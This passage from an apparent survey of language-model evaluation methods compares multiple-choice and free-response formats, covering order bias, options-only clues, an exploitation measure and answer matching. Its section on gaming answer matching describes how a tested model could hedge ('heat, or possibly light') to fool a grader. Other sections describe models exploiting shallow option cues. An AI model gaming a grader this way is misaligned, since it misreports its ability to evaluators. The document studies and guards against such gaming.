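The flip rate is computed from four answers and repeat disagreement from two, so subtracting repeat disagreement from the flip rate can overstate order sensitivity. Suppose a model picks one option 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, whatever the order. Two answers differ 18% of the time, but at least one of four differs from the others 34% of the time. Subtracting would make the model appear to have 16 points of order sensitivity when it has none. The evaluator should compare pairs with pairs, as in the table's difference column, or compare the flip rate over K rotations with the flip rate over K repeats of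 the same order.

The difference between pairs also has an exact meaning. Suppose the model picks option i with probability pᵢ in one order and qᵢ in another, and each call is independent. Two calls in different orders disagree with probability 1 − Σpᵢqᵢ. Two calls in the same order disagree with probability 1 − Σpᵢ² or 1 − Σqᵢ². Subtracting the average of the two same-order figures from the first leaves

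excess disagreement = ½ × Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)².

The excess is zero if the order makes no difference. But because the differences are squared, a small excess can reflect a sizeable effect. GPT-6 Luna's 4.2 points could mean that the order completely changes the answer on 4.2% of items, or that it moves about 20 percentage points of probability from one option to another on every item, since 0.2² is 0.04. GPT-5.6 Terra's 0.5 points would fit a shift of about 7 points on every item. So the results for the first two models rule out frequent large changes from reordering, but not small shifts in probability.

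The formula needs repeats in both orders, while Ok and colleagues repeated only the original one. If the model happens to be less consistent in the other orders, some of the difference will be ordinary noise. A better design asks each item at least twice in every rotation. For four options, that gives eight answers per item. To test whether the excess is real, the evaluator can:

1. Calculate the average disagreement between answers from different rotations, minus the average between answers from the same rotation.
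2. Within each item, shuffle which of the eight answers belongs to which rotation, and calculate the figure again.
3. Repeat the shuffle a few thousand times and see how often the result is at least as large as the real one.

If the order has no effect, the real figure should be similar to a typical shuffled one. Repeating the rotations doubles the computation they require, so an evaluator with a large test could repeat only a random sample of items from each tier. Each tier should have its own baseline, since a model may well be less consistent on harder questions.

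Sensitivity to option order is simpler to measure in open models that run on the evaluator's own machines. Ok and colleagues always took the most probable letter as these models' answer and assumed that repeating a question would give the same answer, so they attributed every changed answer to the order of the options.

### Telling letter bias from position bias

In an ordinary prompt A is always first, so a preference for A and a preference for the first option look the same. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tried to separate them in two ways. They scrambled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C, and they removed the letters and asked the model for the option itself. These were the results for GPT-3.5-turbo:

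| Prompt | MMLU RStd | MMLU accuracy | ARC-Challenge RStd | ARC-Challenge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary letters | 5.5 | 67.2% | 3.3 | 84.3% |
| Scrambled letters | 5.1 | 63.9% | 3.7 | 80.3% |
| No letters | 1.0 | 66.7% | 0.6 | 84.9% |

Scrambling the letters barely changed RStd, but removing them cut it by about four-fifths. If the model simply preferred the first option, scrambling would have spread that preference over all the letters and lowered RStd. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the letters were a major cause of selection bias.

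The pattern was less consistent in other models. LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B still had a pronounced bias without letters, and the bias of two Llama 2 models rose slightly on MMLU and ARC-Challenge. Removing the letters also changes how the model answers. GPT-3.5-turbo had to write out the whole option, and for the open models the researchers compared the probabilities of the options' text. Some of the fall in RStd could come from this change rather than the missing letters.

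It is possible to separate letters from positions without changing how the model answers, and with four options it takes only four prompts. Each option has to appear once at every position and once under every letter, and each position has to carry every letter once. For the radiator question, the prompts could be:

| Prompt | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A. heat | B. light | C. solar | D. electrical |
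| 2 | C. light | D. heat | A. electrical | B. solar |
| 3 | D. solar | C. electrical | B. heat | A. light |
| 4 | B. electrical | A. solar | D. light | C. heat |

A model that prefers the letter A would pick heat, electrical, light and solar, while one that prefers the first position would pick heat, light, solar and electrical. Over many items, the evaluator counts the answers by letter and by position. Uneven counts are evidence of letter bias in the first case and position bias in the second.

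Scrambled letters are unusual, though, and they lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy by 3 to 4 points. This design is therefore best used to further diagnose a bias already found with the ordinary rotations, and its flip rate shouldn't replace the one from those rotations.

### Questions with no content

Meaningless questions show most clearly how a model responds to format alone. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, built NonsenseQA, a set of 1,000 questions, each with four options. The questions and options are made of random words, and the researchers chose the "correct" options at random. Knowledge cannot help, so a model should score about 25%.

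They tested 13 open models with five worked examples in each prompt. In most runs they moved the correct answer to the same letter, such as B, in every test question and all five examples. With ordinary letters, average scores ranged from 40% for Ministral-3 to 95% for GPT-OSS-20B, and seven models averaged more than 65%.

The summary of *ABCD* on its conference page attributes these scores to the letters of the previous answers, the positions of the correct options and the natural order of A to D. Some models, such as GPT-OSS, used the pattern openly, referring to the answers in the examples when they reasoned about the test question. Others, such as Qwen3-8B, scored well above chance without mentioning those answers.

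To find out which parts of the format mattered, Nowak and colleagues varied the labels and the type of answer separately. Replacing the letters with identical dashes lowered scores somewhat. Keeping the letters but asking for the full text of the option lowered them more. Making both changes lowered scores the most, to averages between 27% and 54%. The two models that had scored 95% still got 49% and 54%, so the two changes together don't remove every cue. The correct option was still in the same position each time.

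These scores measure how well a model can follow a pattern, and following one isn't necessarily a fault. When a question has no meaning and the last five answers were all B, B is a sensible guess. It would be more worrying if models relied on such patterns when a question did have an answer, and there is some evidence that they do. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Nemotron-3-Nano scored 64% with the options in their original order and an average of about 89% when the correct answers to the examples and the test question all had the same letter.

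The NonsenseQA results are hard to interpret for the original option order, though the scores from the runs with a repeated correct letter are easier to explain. In the original order the correct letter varies at random, so the examples should not help. Nowak and colleagues write that all the models scored around 25% there, but their detailed results range from 34% to 99%. If the detailed results are right, something other than a repeated letter must have revealed the answers.

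An evaluator running the rotation protocol should either keep the worked examples fixed, with their correct answers spread evenly over the letters, or leave the examples out. If the examples change along with the test question, part of any change in accuracy will come from the examples.

Nonsense questions also make a useful control. If the prompt contains no worked examples, the letters a model chooses on these questions directly measure its preferences when it has nothing else to go on. These choices are probably closer to how it guesses on hard items than to how it answers easy ones. Nowak and colleagues provide code that generates new questions instead of a fixed set, so that developers can't train a model to hide its preferences on the test questions.

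## Measuring what the answer options give away

Reordering the options tests whether a model depends on their positions and letters, but the model still sees the correct answer, which can help it in other ways. Chandak and colleagues give an example from MMLU-Pro, a ten-option extension of MMLU, in which the model must find the total change in entropy when nitrogen gas doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. Nine options are numbers followed by "J/K" and the correct one is just "0", so a model could pick it as the odd one out. Without the options, Gemma 3 27B calculated 2.89 J/K, which is the change in the gas alone and omits the equal and opposite change in its surroundings.

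An evaluator can estimate how much the options help by presenting the same items in different ways:

| What the model sees | What its accuracy indicates |
|---|---|
| Options without the question | How much the options reveal by themselves |
| Question without options | What the model can answer unaided |
| Question first, then options once the model has reasoned | How well it can match its own answer to an option |
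| Question and options together | The ordinary multiple-choice score |
| Question and options, with "none of the above" sometimes replacing the correct one | How much the score depends on the correct answer being listed |

*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) used these five presentations to test 27 models on 15 benchmarks. Eleven of the models were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering.

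### Options without the question

If a model picks the correct option more often than chance without seeing the question, the options must contain a clue. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the correct answer from the options alone, then tested it on items it had not seen. The last column below shows how far its accuracy rose from chance towards a perfect score, which makes tests with different numbers of options comparable.

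| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy from options alone | Share of the distance from chance to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% | 66% |

These figures measure how much information the options contain, which is more than an ordinary model would use. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when given only the options. Even a model that can use such clues may ignore them when it also has the question.

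Some models do quite well from the options alone without being trained to do so, though. In tests by Raman and colleagues, every reasoning model beat every non-reasoning model in this setting, and Qwen3-32B scored 13 points above chance.

A model can score above chance on this test by favoring one letter. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) used 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examinations for judges, and the correct answer is A in 28.9% of them. When shown only the options, Llama 3.1 8B answered A 92% of the time and scored 29.2%, which is above chance but shows no understanding of the options. To remove this effect, Ovcharov put the correct answer at each letter in turn and averaged the four scores, so that anything above 25% comes from the content of the options.

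Ovcharov also tried to repair the test. Ovcharov gave Claude Haiku 4.5 each item's options without the question eight times, in random orders, and dropped every item it got right at least five times. On the remaining 8,128 items, Haiku scored 20.4% without the question, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%. After the correction for letter preference, GPT-5.6 was still 26.5 points above chance and Gemini 3.1 Pro was 24.0 points above. Fourteen of the 18 models not used for filtering were within 3.1 points of chance. A filter built with one model therefore gives little protection against a stronger one, and evaluators should repeat the options-only test with each new model.

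How much the options give away depends heavily on how they are written. One question in the Ukrainian set asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct option is "perform minor everyday transactions", and one distractor is "perform various everyday transactions". Someone who knows the civil code could recognise the correct phrase without reading the question. On LEXam, another legal test, Ovcharov found only chance performance from the options alone. LEXam's options are of the form "i and iii", referring to statements in the question, so they reveal nothing by themselves.

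Models can sometimes answer correctly without seeing the question by inferring it from the options. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the answer options from three benchmarks. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC. The researchers then read the written reasoning of three other models and found that these models often tried to work out the missing question. On ARC, when a model guessed at the question, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if it then chose the correct answer and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one.

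The researchers also found shallow clues. One question was what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, with the options car engine, refrigerator, frying pan and glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the car engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model no longer found the correct answer.

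Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, although these samples passed several consistency checks. Reconstructing a question from its answer options takes knowledge of the subject, so a high options-only score doesn't prove that a benchmark is worthless. But both kinds of help matter in a study of answer formats, because a model that has to answer without options gets neither.

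### The exploitation measure

Raman and colleagues measure how much a model gains from the options beyond what random guessing would give it. They call this exploitation:

E = (M − 1/k) − F × (k − 1)/k,

where M is multiple-choice accuracy, F is free-response accuracy and k is the number of options. The formula is easier to read when rearranged:

E = M − [F + (1 − F)/k].

The part in square brackets is the score of a model that chooses correctly whenever it can answer without the options and guesses at random otherwise. Suppose a model scores 95% on four-option questions and 77% on the same questions as free response. If it guessed at random on the other 23%, it would score 0.77 + 0.23 × 0.25 = 82.75%. E is therefore 95 − 82.75 = 12.25 points. Lucky guesses can explain the other 5.75 points of the 18-point difference between the formats.

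High free-response accuracy limits E in the same way that high accuracy limits the flip rate. M cannot exceed 100%, so

E ≤ (1 − 1/k) × (1 − F),

which for four options is 0.75 × (1 − F). Dividing E by this limit shows how much of the possible gain the model achieved:

| Free response | Multiple choice | E | Largest possible E | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 75% | 20 points | 45 points | 44% |
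| 77% | 95% | 12.25 points | 17.25 points | 71% |
| 97% | 99% | 1.25 points | 2.25 points | 56% |

The model in the top row exploits the options most as measured by E, but the model in the middle row makes better use of them on the questions where they could help. Neither figure is enough by itself, because E doesn't reflect this difference and the share of the limit becomes very noisy when free-response accuracy is close to 100%. At 97% accuracy, a tier of 300 items has only nine that the model fails to answer without the options.

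Raman and colleagues met this problem with o3, the strongest model they tested. It scored 77.34% on free response, which they write "makes it hard to diagnose how exploitative it can be". With that score, its E could not have exceeded 17 points on four-option questions. The limit also helps explain the surprising result that the three reasoning models with the highest E all had fewer than 14 billion parameters. Nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with options, so the larger ones could improve on the smaller ones mainly in free response, and a higher free-response score lowers E.

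For the same reason, E should be small in the easy tier. If a model's free-response accuracy is 97% on easy items and 50% on hard ones, E can be at most 2.25 points on the easy items and 37.5 points on the hard ones.

### How models use the options

In the study by Raman and colleagues, models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning. Random guessing explains only part of this gain. Models may also work out an approximate answer and choose the closest option. Reasoning models did this on about 23% of the questions they got right with options and wrong without them.

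*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) found the same behavior in three frontier models. When a model's answer without the options was far from the true value, it often calculated the same wrong value with the options and then chose the option closest to it. Sometimes it wrote that its result was not among the options.

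But strict grading may account for part of the measured gap. Raman and colleagues checked free responses with fixed rules instead of a second model. Their program rounds the reference answer to as many decimal places as the model gave, then requires an exact match. If the reference answer is 2.89 and the model writes 2.887, the program marks the response wrong. Any correct answer that the program rejects lowers F and so raises E, even though the options played no part.

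The researchers tested what happens when a model cannot reason about the options. They had it answer the question first, then showed it the options and allowed only a single letter in reply. In this setup, multiple-choice accuracy remained a good guide to free-response accuracy. Some models chose a wrong option after answering correctly, so the researchers counted a question as right if the model got it right in either step.

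They also estimated how much models gain from reading the question and options together, over and above what the options reveal alone:

combined gain = (M − O) − (S − 1/k),

where O is accuracy from the options alone and S is accuracy when either step counts. For example, if M is 90%, O is 35%, S is 75% and there are four options, the combined gain is (90 − 35) − (75 − 25) = 5 points. The gain was positive for all but one of the models they compared in this way.

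This two-step test works less well for reasoning models, most of which can't be made to answer with a single letter. They start reasoning again when they see the options and can use those options to correct their first answer. Qwen3 models are an exception because the evaluator can turn off their reasoning for the second step.

### Replacing the correct answer with "none of the above"

A model that works by elimination, or by picking the closest option, should do worse when the correct answer is sometimes missing. Raman and colleagues replaced one option in each four-option question with "none of the above". It took the place of the correct answer in a quarter of the items and of a random distractor in the rest. They worded it "No other option is correct" because they also shuffled the options.

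A simple reference point for the size of the drop is a model that never chooses this option. It can be right on at most 75% of the items. If it normally scores 95%, and does equally well on the items that keep their correct answer, it will score about 71%.

For most reasoning models, accuracy fell by 2 to 15 points when they reasoned before seeing the altered options. When "none of the above" was correct, DeepSeek R1 70B chose it 58% of the time and a wrong option the other 42%. When the correct answer was still listed, it wrongly chose "none of the above" only 6% of the time. This suggests that the model accepted listed answers too readily, and that the drop was not simply due to a tendency to pick an unusual option.

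With the question hidden, the replacement reduced the reasoning models' lead over other models from 12.6 to 5.3 points. But part of that reduction came from the reasoning models overusing "none of the above". They chose it 56% of the time, more than twice as often as it was correct, apparently because they treated the task as a trick question.

A single accuracy figure combines two kinds of error, accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones, so an evaluator should report both error rates, as *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) does in a related test.

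The ICML 2026 conference summary of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* covers the same 27 models and 15 benchmarks, and adds the finding that the wrong option a model chooses is often misleading about the mistake it made. If a model calculates 2.89 J/K and then picks 3.2 J/K because it is the closest option, an analysis of the chosen options would record an error that the model never made.

### Whether a correct choice means a correct answer

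Two formats can give similar totals while crediting a model for different items. Chandak and colleagues therefore compared grading methods item by item. They used the hardest level of the MATH dataset, where a program can check free-response answers reliably, and measured agreement with Scott's π:

π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Scott's π is 1 when two scoring methods agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Suppose a model can solve 50 of 100 problems unaided, and on a multiple-choice version it gets 75 right, including 45 that it can solve unaided and 30 that it can't. The two methods agree on 65 problems, the 45 that the model gets right both ways and the 20 that it gets wrong both ways. Given how often each method marks a problem right, they would agree on about 53% by chance, so π is (0.65 − 0.53)/(1 − 0.53), or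 about 0.25.

The real results for Qwen2.5-7B were similar:

| Grading method | Agreement with true correctness (π) |
|---|---|
| Scored completions | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Judging each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek v3 grading free responses without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Answer matching with a 1.7-billion-parameter model | 0.97 |
| Answer matching with DeepSeek v3 | 0.98 |

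About 85% of the multiple-choice disagreements were items that the model got right with options but could not solve without them. Judging the options separately gave about 50% overall accuracy, close to the 52% from answer matching, but the two methods often counted different items as correct, so they are not interchangeable.

Because the matcher has the reference answer, it only has to check whether two answers mean the same thing, which a small model can do even for problems it couldn't solve. Answer matching also cost no more than multiple choice in these tests, because the models being tested wrote longer replies when they were given options.

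On GPQA Diamond, free response lowered accuracy by more than 20 points, and the best model scored about 60%. Free response also moved some open models down the ranking of 17 models and several smaller commercial models up.

### Results on newer models

The gap persists in 2026 models, though its size varies widely. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 14 models on medical questions, and the models' mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% without answer options. The two largest drops were in models specialised for medicine. The study removed the options from every question in three benchmarks, apparently without first excluding questions that depend on them, so the 31-point drop probably overestimates what the options give away.

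High multiple-choice scores could also come from memorisation, so the researchers showed models only the options and asked them to write the missing question. The strongest models succeeded for about one question in four. But their multiple-choice accuracy held up on the questions they could not reconstruct, which suggests that memorised questions account for little of that accuracy.

In *VIRA-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models understand videos of online tutoring, two models scored 12.1 and 11.7 points lower without answer options. With the question and options but no video, they scored just under 30%, slightly above chance. The options therefore helped mostly when the models also had the video.

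*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots with web search on questions about that day's BBC news. On one day, the chatbots answered the questions both with five options and as free response, producing 850 pairs of answers. Accuracy was 86.9% with options and 70.2% to 71.1% without them, depending on which of three models graded the replies. E was about 10 points after allowing for guesses among five options.

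Gemini 3 Pro lost 11 points and Grok 4 lost 13, while the much weaker GPT-4o mini lost 22. This looks like evidence that strong models depend less on the options, but near the ceiling the same disturbance costs fewer points. Individual multiple-choice scores from the main two-week study allow a rough comparison of the odds:

| Model | Multiple choice | After the loss | Odds before | Odds after | Odds divided by |
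|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 82.7% | 14.9 | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 47.0% | 2.2 | 0.9 | 2.5 |

By this measure, removing the options affected Gemini 3 Pro at least as much. The comparison is approximate because the losses come from a different day and Gemini 3 Pro answered only 100 of the paired questions.

The six models ranked the same in both formats, unlike those in the study by Chandak and colleagues. With only six models, some of them far apart in ability, the order was less likely to change.

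Multiple choice can also hide damage to a model. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) examined pruned models, from which developers have removed some of the weights to make them cheaper to run. As a share of the accuracy a model could lose in each format, the loss from pruning was 0.21 in free response but only 0.05 in multiple choice.

### When options lower the score

Answer options don't always help. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) gave three open models 60 descriptions of medical cases and asked how urgently each patient needed care, on four levels from staying at home to going to an emergency department. In one format, the model had to reply with a letter. In the other, it wrote its advice freely, and two other models assigned the advice to a level.

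| Model | Letter, original order | Letter, average over other orders | Free response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.0% | 69.8% | 71.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81.7% | 78.9% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0% | 72.8% | 68.3% |

Multiple choice understated Gemma 3 4B's score by almost 17 points, which would make its E negative. Reassigning the letters to different levels of care removed nearly all of the difference, so the particular arrangement of the options was the problem. The larger Gemma model and Qwen3-8B scored higher with multiple choice, although the Qwen3-8B difference was well within what chance could produce on 60 cases. An evaluator should therefore average over option orders before comparing multiple choice with free response, to separate the effect of having options from the effect of one particular order.

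A companion study of commercial models shows how misleading a single case can be. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) asked five models about a patient with asthma, 25 times in each format. With free response, every model recommended emergency care every time. When the models had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 of 25 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never, while the two Claude models still recommended it every time.

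The researchers first concluded that natural conversation rescues performance, but withdrew that general claim after testing six models on all 60 cases from the original benchmark:

| Wording of the case | Letter | Free response |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.8% | 80.6% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | 84.4% | 78.7% |

Free response was now slightly worse, and the grading seems to be part of the reason. On four emergency cases with patient-style wording, graders rated the advice as not urgent enough 50% of the time with free response and 21% with letters. All the free-response failures advised being seen the same day, and often added that the patient should go to an emergency department if a test result was bad. The graders had to reduce this conditional advice to one of four levels, and chose "within 24 to 48 hours". When a question has no short, definite answer, free-response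 scores may reflect the grading scale more than the model.

### Questions that need their options

To find questions that make no sense without their options, Raman and colleagues searched for phrases such as "which of the following" and for questions that ended mid-sentence. Removing these questions cut MMLU-Pro from 12,032 questions to 7,130.

Chandak and colleagues were stricter. They had DeepSeek v3 rate how well each question could be answered without its options, and kept about 5,500 from MMLU-Pro. Two people then examined 800 of these and agreed that 493 were specific enough and had a single correct answer. If the same proportion held for the rest, less than 30% of the original benchmark would be usable this way. On GPQA Diamond, 126 of 198 questions passed.

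Filtering usually kept questions with numerical answers but removed a large share of those in law, psychology and history. A free-response comparison on the remaining items therefore provides little evidence about those subjects. The evaluator should filter the pool before building and balancing the tiers.

Both formats must also use the same filtered items. Suppose a model scores 90% with options on the full benchmark, 94% with options on the filtered items, and 75% on the filtered items as free response. Removing the options lowers the score by 19 points, but comparing the free-response score with the published 90% would show a drop of only 15 points.

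Rewriting can save some questions that a filter would discard. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, turned 11,842 questions from six benchmarks into multiple-choice, true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and free-response versions. They used only questions that at least three of four language models judged suitable. Human reviewers found that about 92% of a sample of rewrites kept the original answer. Roughly one in twelve may therefore have changed it, which is too many to leave unchecked in a small tier.

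Liu and colleagues use the matched versions to compute a stricter measure than average accuracy, dividing the number of items a model solves in all four formats by the number it solves in at least one. Before extra training, GLM4-9B solved only about 12% of the items in all four formats.

### Errors and gaming in answer matching

Even a good matcher makes mistakes, and these can be mistaken for a format effect. Suppose it rejects 5% of correct answers and accepts 2% of wrong ones. The measured accuracy is then 0.95 × F + 0.02 × (1 − F), where F is the true free-response accuracy.

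| Tier | True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 90.4% | −4.7 points |
| Medium | 75% | 71.8% | −3.3 points |
| Hard | 50% | 48.5% | −1.5 points |

The matcher lowers scores most in the easy tier, where the model gives the most correct answers for it to wrongly reject. An evaluator could therefore conclude that removing the options hurt the model most on easy questions, even if the options had given it no help. To prevent this, evaluators should check a sample of accepted and rejected replies by hand in every tier, then use the rates of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections to correct the scores.

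A model could also game the matcher. Asked about the radiator, it might reply "heat, or possibly light", and the matcher might accept the reply because part of it fits. Chandak and colleagues did not test how well matchers resist such replies, and they warn that developers will optimise for whatever method evaluators use. They asked models to put a final answer between marked tags and graded only that, which discards hedging in the rest of the reply but not inside the tags. Evaluators should therefore also instruct the matcher to reject any reply that offers more than one answer. Chandak and colleagues also suggest reporting multiple-choice results alongside answer-matching results, since a model that does well only when another model grades it should be examined more closely.

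## Separating hard questions from hard formats

A model can fail an item because of its content or its format, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two. If an evaluator assigns difficulty tiers using only one format, the hard tier may include many questions that are hard only in that format. ARC-Challenge, the best-documented example, looked far harder for language models than it was, largely because of how evaluators asked the questions.

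### How ARC-Challenge got its name

The research institute AI2 (2018) built ARC from 7,787 science exam questions. Its Challenge set contains the 2,590 questions that two simple programs both got wrong. One program searched a collection of text for relevant sentences, and the other relied on how often words occur together.

*Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (2018), which introduced the ARC dataset, found that no system did significantly better than chance on the Challenge set, though systems generally scored between 55% and 65% on the Easy set. But nearly all of these systems began with a similar text search, so they tended to fail on the same questions. In *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset* (2018), Boratko, Padigela and colleagues found that simple searches returned irrelevant sentences even though the text collection often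 contained enough information to answer. The "Challenge" label therefore depended from the beginning on the weaknesses of one method.

### The same questions with and without options

Many developers later tested language models on ARC with scored completions, where the model never sees the options together. Borchmann (2024), in *In Case You Missed It*, argued that this was the main reason ARC-Challenge looked so much harder than ARC-Easy. Borchmann (2025), in *ARC ‘Challenge’ Is Not That Challenging*, the published version of the paper, gives these results for eight models:

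| Model | Easy, scored completions | Challenge, scored completions | Easy, lettered options | Challenge, lettered options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 86% | 67% | 98% | 95% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 83% | 63% | 99% | 95% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 77% | 59% | 98% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84% | 64% | 98% | 93% |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 82% | 60% | 97% | 93% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 86% | 67% | 97% | 91% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 85% | 66% | 95% | 85% |
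| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 55% | 93% | 82% |

With lettered options, every model did much better, and the gap between the two sets shrank. For Mistral Large, it fell from about 18 points to 3. The ranking changed too. On the Challenge set, Mixtral 8x7B beat Qwen 2.5 72B by 3 points with scored completions but trailed it by 10 with lettered options.

Borchmann concludes that the earlier difficulty came mainly from the evaluation method. This is convincing for the low scores, but less so for the gap between Easy and Challenge, because lettered options push scores on both sets towards 100%, which leaves less room for a gap. With scored completions, Llama 3.1 70B's odds of a right answer were 5.3 to 1 on Easy and 1.8 to 1 on Challenge, about three times as high on Easy. With lettered options they were 49 to 1 and 13.3 to 1, nearly four times as high. Ratios for individual models are rough, since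 a score rounded to 98% could mean odds anywhere between 39 to 1 and 66 to 1. But across the eight models, the odds were typically about three times as high on Easy in either format, so by this measure Challenge remained harder than Easy by about as much as before.

The change of format also exaggerated progress between generations of models. Developers rarely said which format they had used, so Borchmann reran 12 models in both formats and checked which result was closer to the published score. Published scores on ARC-Challenge rose 35.5 points from Llama 2 70B (57.4%) to Llama 3 70B (92.9%). When Borchmann ran both models in the same format, the gain was 6.8 points with scored completions and 11.7 with lettered options.

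### Why separate scoring makes questions harder

Some questions are almost impossible to answer without comparing the options. Borchmann gives the example of a question about which of several things most likely has the greatest mass. "Puppy" is right if the other options are a chicken and a lizard, but wrong if they include a horse. GPT-4o classified 31% of the Challenge questions and 21% of the Easy ones as needing this kind of comparison.

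The comparative questions probably don't explain the whole loss on the Challenge set. If Llama 3.1 70B could only guess on these questions when it scored the options separately, but kept its 93% accuracy on the rest, it would score 0.69 × 93% + 0.31 × 25%, or about 72%. It actually scored 64%. On the Easy set, the same calculation gives 83%, close to the actual 84%.

The wording of the options is another likely cause. Cho, So and Lee (2025), in *Choices Speak Louder Than Questions*, scored each option with the question and again with the question left blank. They then checked whether the question or the options' wording contributed more to the difference in score between the model's top two options. With scored completions, wording contributed more in about 50% to 60% of cases, compared with 20% to 40% when the prompt listed the options. A choice that depends mostly on wording can still be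 correct, so these are not error rates.

Correcting for length didn't solve the problem, and on ARC-Challenge it sometimes made it worse. Cho and colleagues also tried a hybrid format, in which the prompt lists the options but the evaluator scores their full text instead of their letters. Wording had less influence in this format too, so the benefit seems to come from listing the options in the prompt, whether or not the model answers with a letter.

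### Benchmarks that changed places

Borchmann found similar effects on OpenBookQA, which tests elementary science combined with common sense, and SIQA, which asks about everyday social situations. The first figure in each cell is for scored completions and the second is for lettered options.

| Model | OpenBookQA | SIQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45% → 74% | 50% → 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% → 89% | 52% → 76% |
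| Mistral Large | 53% → 91% | 52% → 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 47% → 96% | 63% → 81% |

People score 92% on OpenBookQA, so Qwen 2.5 72B looked far worse than people when its answers were scored separately, but slightly better when it was given lettered options. With lettered options, the best models still scored about 5 points below people on SIQA. Borchmann notes that other researchers had used the much larger gap from separate scoring to argue that models might lack social intelligence. People see all the options when they take these tests, so lettered options give the fairer comparison.

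A developer could also use different formats for different benchmarks in the same report. These are the results for Llama 3 70B:

| Benchmark | Published score | Borchmann's run, scored completions | Borchmann's run, lettered options |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 92.9% | 64.2% | 91.3% |
| SIQA | 52.2% | 51.2% | 72.9% |
| OpenBookQA | 47.6% | 48.6% | 88.4% |

The published scores for ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA differ by 45 points, so an evaluator who built tiers from them would put ARC-Challenge in the easy tier and OpenBookQA in the hard one. When both benchmarks use lettered options, the difference is only 3 points.

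Correcting for how probable each option would be without the question recovers part of the loss. On OpenBookQA, with options scored separately, the correction raised Llama 3 70B's score from 48.6% to 59.4%. The older Llama 65B had a corrected score of 60.2%, slightly better than its 59.0% with lettered options.

Borchmann recommends lettered options for nearly all multiple-choice questions, with exceptions such as yes-or-no questions and sentence completion. He acknowledges that lettered options introduce order effects and may make patterns easier to exploit. They can also give away answers, as the previous section showed, so neither a high score with lettered options nor a low score with scored completions reflects only a question's difficulty.

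### Answers that the program could not read

An item can also look hard because the evaluator's program fails to find the model's answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) tested eight small models on a corrected subset of MMLU. They extracted answers from the replies using either fixed text patterns or a language model trained for that task.

| Instruction to the model | Accuracy with fixed patterns | Replies the patterns could not read | Accuracy with the trained extractor |
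|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in a set form | 57.7% | 0.6% | 58.0% |
| Reason first | 57.6% | 8.2% | 60.3% |

Reasoning made no measured difference when fixed patterns were used to extract the models' answers. With the trained extractor, the measured gain was 2.3 points, but that extractor also made more mistakes when the models reasoned first.

The problem may be worse in a hard tier, because models tend to write longer replies to difficult questions. Molfese and colleagues limited replies to 512 tokens, and a model that reaches the limit before answering gets no credit. Evaluators should therefore count unreadable and unfinished replies separately when they estimate difficulty.

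### Making an old benchmark harder

When models score close to the maximum on a benchmark, researchers can write new questions or change how they ask the old ones. The two approaches can lower scores by the same amount for different reasons.

MMLU-Pro makes both the questions and the answer format harder. *WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) describes it as replacing flawed MMLU questions with harder ones and adding more plausible distractors, for up to ten options. The harder questions can test more knowledge. The extra options mainly make a guess less likely to be correct, although a good distractor can also reveal a misunderstanding that the original options missed.

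A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest scores 70% with four options and 64% with ten. A model that knows 95% scores 96.3% and 95.5%. Extra options therefore barely lower a score near the ceiling unless the new distractors mislead the model. The options can also still give away the answer, since a model trained on the options alone scored well above chance on MMLU-Pro.

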